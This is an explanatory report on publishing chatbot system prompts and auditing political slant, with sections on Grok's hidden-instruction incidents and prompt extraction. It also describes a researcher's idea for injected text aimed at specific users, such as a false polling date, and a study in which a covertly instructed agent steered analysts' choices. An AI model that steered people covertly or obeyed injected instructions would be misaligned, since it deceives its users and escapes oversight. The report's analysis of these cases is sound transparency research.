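In February 2025, someone at xAI added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users saw the instruction in Grok's displayed reasoning when they asked it who spread the most misinformation. xAI quickly reversed the change. Its chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone. In a post he later deleted, he wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

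Some accounts misdate the incident. The summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, puts it in February 2024, but the Fortune article it links to is from 24 February 2025. The 2026 edition has the right year.

Publishing the prompt would have exposed this instruction at once. The instruction named two powerful men, one of whom owned the company, so nobody would have needed expertise to see the problem. Grok revealed its instructions when asked, which had much the same effect within days, but most companies don't allow their chatbots to do this.

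### "White genocide"

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other topics. When users asked why, it replied that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. It also produced what it presented as the instruction, which called for including this view in answers "even if the query is unrelated". xAI apologised, undid the change and said an employee had made it without authorisation.

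The exact wording is uncertain because Grok is the only source for it, and the AI Futures Project warns that the chatbot may have made it up. The project also mentions a suggestion that the text reached Grok through a separate tool rather than the system prompt, in which case a rule about prompts would not have covered it.

xAI's own account was that someone had changed the prompt, so publication would probably have exposed the instruction, provided the public copy changed at the same moment as the live one. This is a demanding condition. An employee who could skip the company's review could presumably also have skipped a manual step for publishing the change.

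After this incident xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and promised to keep them up to date.

### The missing line of July 2025

Two months later Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could read the published prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a record of system prompts, picked out two lines as the likely cause, the instruction to assume media bias and one that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the second line on 9 July and added a softer version on 12 July, as Neumann and colleagues show from the public change history.

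But on 12 July xAI blamed other text, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating its public copies by hand, and he urged it to automate the updates.

If xAI's explanation is correct, a knowledgeable reader of the published prompt had therefore suspected the wrong lines, but we have only the company's word for it. In a comment that Willison passes on, the programmer Ian Bicking doubts that the prompt explains everything, since small prompt edits don't turn other companies' models into Nazis. Grok's training had presumably made it easier to push in that direction.

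In the same week, users noticed Grok 4 consulting Musk's views. Its visible searches included one for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The published prompt would not have revealed this behavior, which xAI said didn't come from an instruction. To correct it, xAI added a line to the prompt on 15 July requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

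xAI also explained why Grok 4 sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about the previous week's scandal. Neither the weights nor the prompt contained that answer.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched a chatbot on America.gov, running on both Gemini and Grok, to help people find federal services. On the first day it repeatedly contradicted the president. It told Associated Press reporters that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. According to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, the site began declining "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached, while he was still speaking at the launch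 event. The rest of the headline attributes the change to the White House, but the article doesn't establish who or what caused it.

The next day, the chatbot gave different users different answers. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports asking it at about 9:15 a.m. about the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace, and it refused to answer each time. It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. The Straits Times reports in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that during this period the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The chatbot had therefore stopped contradicting Trump only on certain questions, for some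 users, and apparently for about a day.

David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, offered Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may fall so near the boundary of what the model treats as political that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one refusal can reach many people.

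Chance alone would be a poor explanation for Lotz's morning. If the chatbot refused half of such questions at random, six refusals in a row (three for Lotz and three for the editor) would happen about 1.6% of the time:

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.016

Stored answers make this much less surprising, because the six refusals may not have been separate decisions. But stored answers don't explain as easily why the refusals began during the launch event, after reporters had received direct answers. Somebody may have changed the settings, or a rush of political questions may have triggered an automatic filter.

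The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anybody gave an order.

The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information. The agency Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions did not immediately reply, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought the variation could be due to chance, but that the restrictions might also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

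A published prompt with a dated history would have shown whether anyone edited the instructions on 29 September, but not which model answered a given question or whether the answer was a stored one. These details will matter more from early 2027, when the administration plans to let people use the site for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare.

### Why the known cases are mostly clumsy ones

Outsiders discovered these incidents because the answers were bizarre or because reporters asked a question whose answer they already knew. An instruction to describe one party's tax plan slightly more favorably wouldn't be discovered in either way, so the known cases can't show how common subtle steering is.

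Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering any one subtle instruction. If companies were using 50 of them, the chance that nobody had discovered a single one would be:

(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each subtle instruction had a 2% chance of being discovered, there would still be a 13% chance of finding none out of 100. The 2% is invented, and the true number of subtle instructions could just as well be zero. A public record that contains only blunt cases is consistent with there being many subtle instructions or none.

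The record is also an unreliable measure of which companies steer their chatbots most. Grok answers people in public on X, where thousands can see a strange reply and compare it with others, while ChatGPT's answers usually go to one person. xAI also made its prompts easy to extract. Some of Grok's prominence in the record must come from this visibility, although xAI's internal controls did fail repeatedly.

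### What companies publish today

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that only Anthropic and xAI had published their chatbots' system prompts. Just as few companies had published specifications.

| Company | Chatbot's system prompt | Model specification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published since August 2024, with a record of changes | Published |
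| xAI | Older versions public | No detailed one |
| OpenAI | Not published | Published, with six dated versions by December 2025 |
| Meta | Not published | Promised |
| Google DeepMind, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Not published | No detailed one |

Anthropic's record covers 13 models up to Claude Opus 4.7, several with more than one version of the prompt, so readers can track policy changes. Neumann and colleagues found that within months Claude's instructions went from permitting some sexual or violent creative writing to ruling out graphic examples.

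The prompt for the newer Claude Opus 5 includes a politically delicate passage about Anthropic itself. US government export controls led the company to suspend two models in June 2026. In the passage, which Willison quotes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension, describe it fairly without sharing its own opinions, and refer people to the company's statement. A critic could object that this sends users to one party in the dispute, and can quote the exact wording because Anthropic published it.

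Anthropic's published prompts still leave out the descriptions of tools, such as web search, that the company places in Claude's input along with the prompt. Willison noticed this in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found it was still true in 2026. These descriptions can also contain instructions. An operator that wanted to favour certain news outlets could put a preference for them in the description of the search tool, and the published prompt would look neutral.

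The published prompts also cover only Claude's website and mobile apps, and not the chatbots that other businesses build on Claude.

Businesses that rent a model may also get instructions they didn't write. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface. In his system prompt he asked only for replies in French, and the model gave the correct date in French. OpenAI must therefore have supplied the date in text he couldn't see. Another user extracted what seemed to be that text, which also set how long answers should be. Willison couldn't confirm it but thought it was probably accurate. The contents were harmless, but he wanted OpenAI to document them because customers can't otherwise know everything that goes into the model.

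Some companies are more open about their coding tools than their chatbots. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe are open source, so anyone can read their prompts, but neither company publishes its chatbot's prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, but its coding tool, Claude Code, was closed source when Willison compared these products in December 2025. Chatbots matter far more for public debate, since few people ask coding tools about political issues such as immigration.

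### Whether xAI still publishes Grok's prompts

Two good sources seem to disagree about whether xAI publishes its chatbot's prompts. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI "regularly releases" the full text of Grok's prompts, but noted in the same entry that xAI had last updated them in December 2025.

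xAI's own page on GitHub largely settles the matter. In September 2026 the collection of Grok prompts was still public, with 18 November 2025 as the date of its last update. xAI had updated several of its other projects that same September, so it hadn't abandoned GitHub. The difference between November and December is small and may come from how the site records changes.

The prompts the Future of Life Institute lists there are for Grok 3, Grok 4 and some features on X. xAI withdrew both models from its service for developers on 15 May 2026, according to a notice that Willison reproduces. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection assembled by volunteers, includes a text presented as the prompt for the later Grok 4.2.

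xAI's published prompts are still public, but the company has stopped keeping its promise to update them. They are useful for studying the events of 2025 but provide very little information about what Grok's users get now. xAI may not have changed the wording since November 2025, but that would be surprising, because it changed the wording several times in one week in July that year.

xAI made its promise under pressure from a scandal and let it lapse once attention had moved on. It reacted in a similar way in July 2026, when users found that its coding tool could upload whole folders of their private files. Within about a day xAI had released the tool's code, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, records. Openness of this kind is welcome, but the company can end it without telling anyone.

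### Shorter prompts

In July 2026 Anthropic said it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no loss in its coding tests. It had written many of the old rules to prevent weaker models' worst mistakes, and some were wrong for particular situations. Anthropic said the newer models could rely on their own judgement. It had also moved some instructions into separate files that the tool loads only when a task needs them.

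If chatbot companies come to rely more on training and less on instructions, a published prompt will reveal less. A company could also publish its short standing prompt but leave out instructions that load only when someone mentions a certain subject, such as an election. A disclosure rule would have to cover every instruction the operator can add, not just the text at the top of each conversation.

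The Claude Code figure is only weak evidence that this is happening to chatbots, because it comes from a programming tool and Anthropic measured the effect on programming. Nobody has shown that a company could cut its political instructions by four-fifths and get the same answers.

Some instructions will also remain in prompts because training is too slow. A model can't have learned about events after its training data ends, which is why Anthropic had to tell Claude Opus 5 about the export controls in the prompt. It also can't have learned about a candidate who entered a race last week, so an operator that wants to influence answers about a current campaign will often need to use the prompt or the search results.

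Operators also use prompts to correct habits that a model picked up in training. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the model's excessive flattery while the company worked on the problem. In April 2026 its instructions for Codex banned talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, presumably because the model kept mentioning them. Readers can learn something about the weights from such lines. A published instruction to stop praising a particular politician, for example, would be a strong hint that the model had been doing so.

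### What users want to see

Neumann and colleagues studied what system prompts contain and what people think of them. They collected 1,309 prompts from official releases and public collections and sorted the instructions into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its style, its values and its safety rules. They then surveyed 109 people, explaining what system prompts are, showing real examples, and asking about benefits, risks and preferences for disclosure.

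Of the participants, 43% had known that such instructions existed, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had been unaware. Asked to divide 100 points among ten possible risks, participants gave the most to biased worldviews, an average of 16 points. One participant worried that a prompt "could reflect the company's agenda".

About 68% of respondents definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice. The full prompt was the most popular format, but it drew only 27% of the choices, against 23% for a summary. Respondents wanted the information when they first use a chatbot (60%) or when the company updates it (55%). A notice of changes would have helped people who tried America.gov in its first two days.

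Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. Some doubted they could predict what their edits would do.

These results show that people like the idea of disclosure when someone explains it to them, but they are less informative about what people would do with it. The sample was small and used AI a lot, with 44% doing so every day. Asking for transparency in a survey also takes little effort, whereas reading Claude's published prompts means getting through thousands of words. The researchers didn't test whether participants would read a prompt, recognise a slant in it, or trust the chatbot less afterwards.

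### Whether publication helps attackers

The usual objection to publishing prompts is that attackers can study how a safety rule is worded and look for requests that the wording doesn't cover. About 73% of participants in the survey accepted security risks as a valid argument against publication, and 57% accepted the danger of misuse, but most still wanted transparency.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could use these details to plant text that affected only certain people, such as an order to replace one city's name with another for users in the United States (Willison, *57 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). The same method could give voters in one state a false polling date.

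But xAI had not yet published Grok's prompts when Rehberger worked this out. Secrecy didn't protect Grok, and it often fails elsewhere. People have obtained prompts by asking ChatGPT to repeat the start of the conversation, and by asking a web-design tool to build a page displaying its own instructions. The most popular collection of such prompts on GitHub had about 65,900 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, when Neumann and colleagues checked in July 2025. A determined attacker can start with that collection, so keeping the official text private mainly inconveniences people who wouldn't search for leaked prompts or try to extract them, including most users and many journalists.

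Anthropic's experience also counts against the objection that publishing prompts helps attackers. It has published Claude's prompts for more than two years, across more than a dozen models, and would probably have stopped if this had caused serious attacks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic withholds the tool descriptions, which may be more useful to someone who wants to misuse Claude's access to files or websites.

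The objection is strongest for text that describes a particular defence, such as the phrases that trigger a filter, and companies could redact that. It has little force against publishing instructions about politics.

Relying on leaks hurts companies too, because outsiders can't tell whether a leaked prompt is in use. In February 2025 a prompt turned up inside the coding program Windsurf that cast the model as a programmer who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and promised a billion dollars for good work. Willison found the text in the program himself, so it was genuine. An engineer at the company then said it was for research and the product didn't use it. He may well have been right, but users couldn't check because the company hadn't published the real prompt.

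## Tests of live chatbots by outsiders

Outsiders can question a chatbot and score its answers without the company's permission. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2026. They found slants that the companies hadn't announced, but they could rarely tell from the answers alone where a slant came from.

### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a test that The Washington Post ran on six models in June 2026. The newspaper used more than two dozen questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, including one about Citizens United, the Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter marked each answer as giving a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times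 and had another AI model sort those answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. The right-wing site Gab says it built its model, Arya, on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

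OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Anthropic objected, fairly, that Claude normally has more room for context. It is hard to set out both sides of the health-care debate in 30 words, though Gemini usually managed it. The test probably shows which argument a model keeps when it has room for only one. Some older tests were even more artificial. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticised a study whose prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion.

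Other tests have produced different results for Grok. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left (The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)). In Anthropic's own test, which compares how a model handles matching requests from opposite political sides, an earlier version, Grok 4, scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above Claude (Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*). The tests used different questions and scoring, and at least some used different versions of Grok, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a politician could cite whichever one suited him.

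### Why the website may answer differently

The Post tested the models through their APIs, which businesses use to build products on them, and supplied its own system prompt. It therefore tested GPT-5.5 without the instructions, memory and filters that ChatGPT adds. If Arya's conservatism comes partly from a system prompt written by Gab, the Post's prompt may have replaced it.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to the websites and matching APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026 (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They switched off memory, used a fresh browser for each trial, and submitted each prompt to the website and the API within seconds. Across nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large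 as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

They then tried to recreate the websites' behaviour by adding system prompts that circulate online and by varying the sampling and reasoning settings. Some changes shifted the answers, but they didn't reliably close the gap. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so official ones might work better. The companies also don't reveal exactly which model version the website uses.

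None of the nine tests measured political slant, although one covered social bias and another covered flattery. So nobody can say how much the Post's 80% differs from the figure for ChatGPT's website.

### Princeton's audit inside users' own accounts

A team at Princeton tested ChatGPT in the accounts of people who already used it, rather than through the API. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the midterm elections.

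Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

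The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. To find the effect of memory, the researchers subtracted the chance variation between repeated answers:

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

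Suppose a Democrat's answers score −2 and −1 with memory, and 0 and +1 without it. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, which average 2. The two answers within each setting are 1 point apart, and subtracting that from 2 gives a memory effect of 1 point.

The actual effect was much smaller: 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. The first result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), and the second is less certain (p < 0.05).

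An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that nearly every answer moved slightly, or that one answer in thirty moved by three points. The second would be more worrying, and the project gives an example of a three-point shift. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. But the judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The differences seem to come mostly from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in Nieman Lab, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

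An answer can become more balanced by moving towards the user's party. In the project's other example, an Ohio Republican asked for voting advice with drug prices in mind. The judges scored the answer at −1.5 without memory and at 0 with it, and 0 is the balanced point on their scale.

AI judges may have political leanings, but that matters less here than in the Post's kind of test. If a judge rates everything half a point too far left, the error disappears when the researchers subtract one score from another. But a judge might sometimes guess which answers used memory if those answers mention the user's job or family.

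The results are preliminary, and the project warns that its numbers may change. The participants were people willing to install the extension and share their answers, after hiding anything they wanted to keep private. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location, so the audit may understate the full effect of personalisation.

The results give no sign that OpenAI wanted to flatter partisans. Chatbot memory is meant to tailor answers to what a user has said before, so a user who has worried about factory jobs can expect to hear more about them.

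### What a clean account misses

Auditors usually test chatbots through new accounts or an API, with no history of earlier conversations. This makes their results easier to repeat, but it misses how memory of past conversations can change the answers real users get. Averaging real users' scores can also hide this effect. If memory moves the answers Democrats get 0.08 points to the left and the answers Republicans get 0.08 points to the right, the average shift across equal numbers of both is zero.

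Tests on clean accounts could also miss deliberate steering by an operator. An instruction that applied only to users whose memory notes suggested they were undecided would never affect a clean account. A field audit might miss it too. If the instruction applied to 2% of users, a sample of 160 would include about three of them, too few to distinguish its effect from the usual variation.

Users may not know what their chatbot has stored about them. In a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, ChatGPT had created 96% without the user asking, according to Columbia Journalism Review. About 28% contained information that European law classes as sensitive. An auditor who wants to test realistic accounts therefore has to ask people for access to private material.

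Researchers can also test chatbots with invented users. In *AI Pandering*, AI-controlled personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to personas on different sides. Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT study of the 2024 election found that models' answers tended to change when the user added a single sentence such as "I am a Democrat".

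The effects in *AI Pandering* look much larger than those in the Princeton study, though the two studies measured different things. The invented users had just spent a whole conversation on politics, whereas a real person's memory notes may be mostly about recipes and work. Tests with invented users are a good way to find out whether a chatbot can adapt to someone's politics, but they probably overstate how much it usually does.

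### Protest flyers about kings and presidents

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested for a different kind of slant, reluctance to criticise certain governments. The Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 and published the results in July. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control, and one of the models was Meta's.

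The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. They wrote seven requests, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion, and made each one five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses. Automated classifiers identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

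The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, against 14% for the others. Adjusted for differences between models and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places (plausible range 2.75 to 27). The range is wide partly because the study compared only ten places. Requests for opinions showed no such gap, and the models refused nearly all requests involving violence, wherever the target was.

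Some of the models accounted for most of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places and 16% of those about other places, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The figures for individual models need some caution because some rows are probably mislabelled. The Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but its table on Taiwan shows that model refusing a quarter of them.

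The simplest explanation is that the models absorbed restrictive countries' laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. But this doesn't account for Taiwan, which has no such restrictions in practice and had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Perhaps the models learned to treat anything involving China as sensitive. Their answers may also have been cautious to protect users from arrest, since many that advised against protesting in restrictive places mentioned risk.

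The models' own explanations don't establish why they refuse a request. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president and gave the reason that it couldn't target any political figure in any country. But it made the same flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles every time the researchers asked.

### Tracing a slant to its cause

The Board says it can't determine the causes, which could be the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or some combination. AEI, a think tank, contrasts this admission with the FTC's proposed statement on deceptive steering, which AEI considers speculative about companies' ideological motives.

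Testers can rule out some causes without a company's help. The Post and the Board replaced the usual system prompt with their own, and the Board also turned off the cloud providers' safety filters. So the slants they found came mostly from the weights, unless a provider had added text that testers couldn't see, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

It is much harder to separate the causes within the weights. A model might lean left because its training text does, because the people who rated its answers preferred left-leaning ones, or because an executive asked for it. All three could produce the same sentence about Citizens United. How far a test result should change our minds depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than another:

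odds of a deliberate slant after the test = odds before × P(result | deliberate) ÷ P(result | accidental)

If the odds of a deliberate slant were 1 to 9 before the test, and a left lean is equally likely under both explanations, finding one leaves the odds at 1 to 9. A stranger pattern would be more informative. If a model were generally balanced but praised one minor senator, and this was four times as likely under a deliberate slant as under the other explanation, the odds would rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that the slant was deliberate.

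The Post's results suggest that much of the left lean was accidental, because models whose owners wanted the opposite also leaned left. A lean can therefore appear without deliberate choices, though OpenAI may still have made some.

A government can also influence a model without anyone at the company knowing. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a Nature study from May that found American models are vulnerable when they train on foreign-language text shaped by governments. ChatGPT said China isn't generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

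Some chatbot errors originate outside the model. In October 2026, The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides. Many of the errors came from unreliable websites that the chatbots cited, some of them apparently written with AI (Schaul and Duncan 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). A tester who looked only at the guides might have attributed those errors to the models' weights.

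### Neutral compared with what?

Measuring slant requires a definition of neutral, and people disagree about what it should be. The Post counted an answer as neutral if it presented both sides. Gemini did best by that standard, but it also presented both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and many people would think less of a chatbot for that. No other model offered an argument for conquest.

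Public opinion could also serve as the neutral point. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so by this standard they leaned left. But majorities change over time and differ between countries, and they can be wrong about facts. A third approach is to ask readers whether answers seem slanted. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers did this with 10,000 Americans and found that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views. This approach would miss a slant too subtle for readers to notice.

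Ceren Budak, who studies technology and politics at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Others argue that a middle position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

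Princeton's audit largely avoids the dispute over what counts as a fair answer because it compares ChatGPT with itself. A conservative and a socialist who disagree about the fair answer on tariffs can still agree that memory changed ChatGPT's answer. The audit can't show whether ChatGPT was fair to begin with, but this kind of comparison is usually better for detecting hidden influence, because the aim is to find what somebody added.

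### Disclosures that would separate the causes

Outsiders can make such comparisons only for things they can switch on and off. ChatGPT users can turn off memory, but they can't turn off the system prompt or ask for the model as it was before human raters influenced it. Each possible cause therefore calls for a different disclosure.

| Possible cause | What the company would disclose | What a tester could then do |
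|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All instructions in use, with dates | Remove an instruction and ask again |
| Memory | The notes used for a particular answer | Ask again with different notes |
| Filters and choice of model | The rules, and the exact model version behind each answer | Send the question straight to that version |
| Web search | The pages retrieved and the rules for ranking them | Ask again with other pages |
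| Text used in early training | The model before fine-tuning, and a description of the text | Check whether the lean was already there |
| Human raters | Their instructions and a sample of their ratings | Check whether they rewarded one side |
| Deliberate training | The specification and records of training decisions | Look for a request to favour someone |

A company could provide the first four fairly easily, because its computers already handle this information whenever they produce an answer. It could let users download the information for their own conversations, which would also make field audits much more informative. The early version of a model is more sensitive because it hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it would be better to give it to a vetted auditor than to the public. Some developers of open-weight models already publish both the early and final versions.

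The Oversight Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a law or official pressure has influenced a refusal. Testers would struggle to detect this influence, because a refusal to mock the Thai king looks the same whether or not the Thai government asked for it.

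## Experiments on whether a hidden lean changes what people decide

Experimenters can test whether a chatbot's hidden lean changes people's minds because they write the hidden instruction themselves and choose at random who gets it. Outside testers can show only that the chatbot leans one way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. Its subject was farming rather than politics, but it used an ordinary hidden system prompt, and the people it influenced were professionals.

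### A farm programme and five coin flips

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what caused an outcome. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand it or end it. On the way they faced four analytical decisions, and a competent analyst could have defended either option in each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the full set:

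| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | The whole membership | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
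| Final recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

These choices can determine whether a programme counts as a success. A programme that makes farmers spend heavily on fertiliser may raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the hidden prompt instructed the agent to argue for. The agent was also instructed to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

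On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have done so 50% of the time by chance, which makes the effect sound like 36 points, but Herdagdelen and colleagues put it at 72. They were comparing two groups of analysts. If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time whichever side it takes, then 86% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and only 14% choose it when the agent favours the other measure:

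effect of the lean = 86% − (100% − 86%) = 72 percentage points

If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72% of the decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those (14% of all decisions) matched the agent's lean by chance, for a total of 86% that matched.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). If the coin had split the analysts evenly, 17 points would be about four people out of 25. A trial of this size can't reliably detect an effect that small.

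But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an analysis outside their registered plan, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An operator that wanted the programme cancelled might therefore have its agent argue only for a particular measure of success, and the analyst would decide to recommend cancellation unaided. This result comes from one small sample and needs repeating with more people.

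### What the analysts said afterwards

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

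Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same problem would affect any system that depends on users to report hidden steering, since users may, like these analysts, be unaware of it.

The agent swayed the analysts' decisions without lying. According to KIberblick, it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and it usually gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side. For 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many probably had no opinion to begin with, but that only partly explains the agent's influence, because analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

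The trial's main limitation is that the analysts had nothing to lose by following the agent. The cooperative was fictional, the data were synthetic, and both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's suggestion was a sensible way to save time. The trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad option, or one that conflicted with their political views. They knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering late leaves more room to choose an analysis that gives the desired result, though that could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

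Without any assigned views, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts at a hundred organisations who used this agent would therefore mostly get the same advice on questions with no single right answer, even though nobody had instructed it to give that advice.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

People care more about immigration than about how to weight farms, so they might resist a political lean more strongly. The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers prompted the model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive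 conversation.
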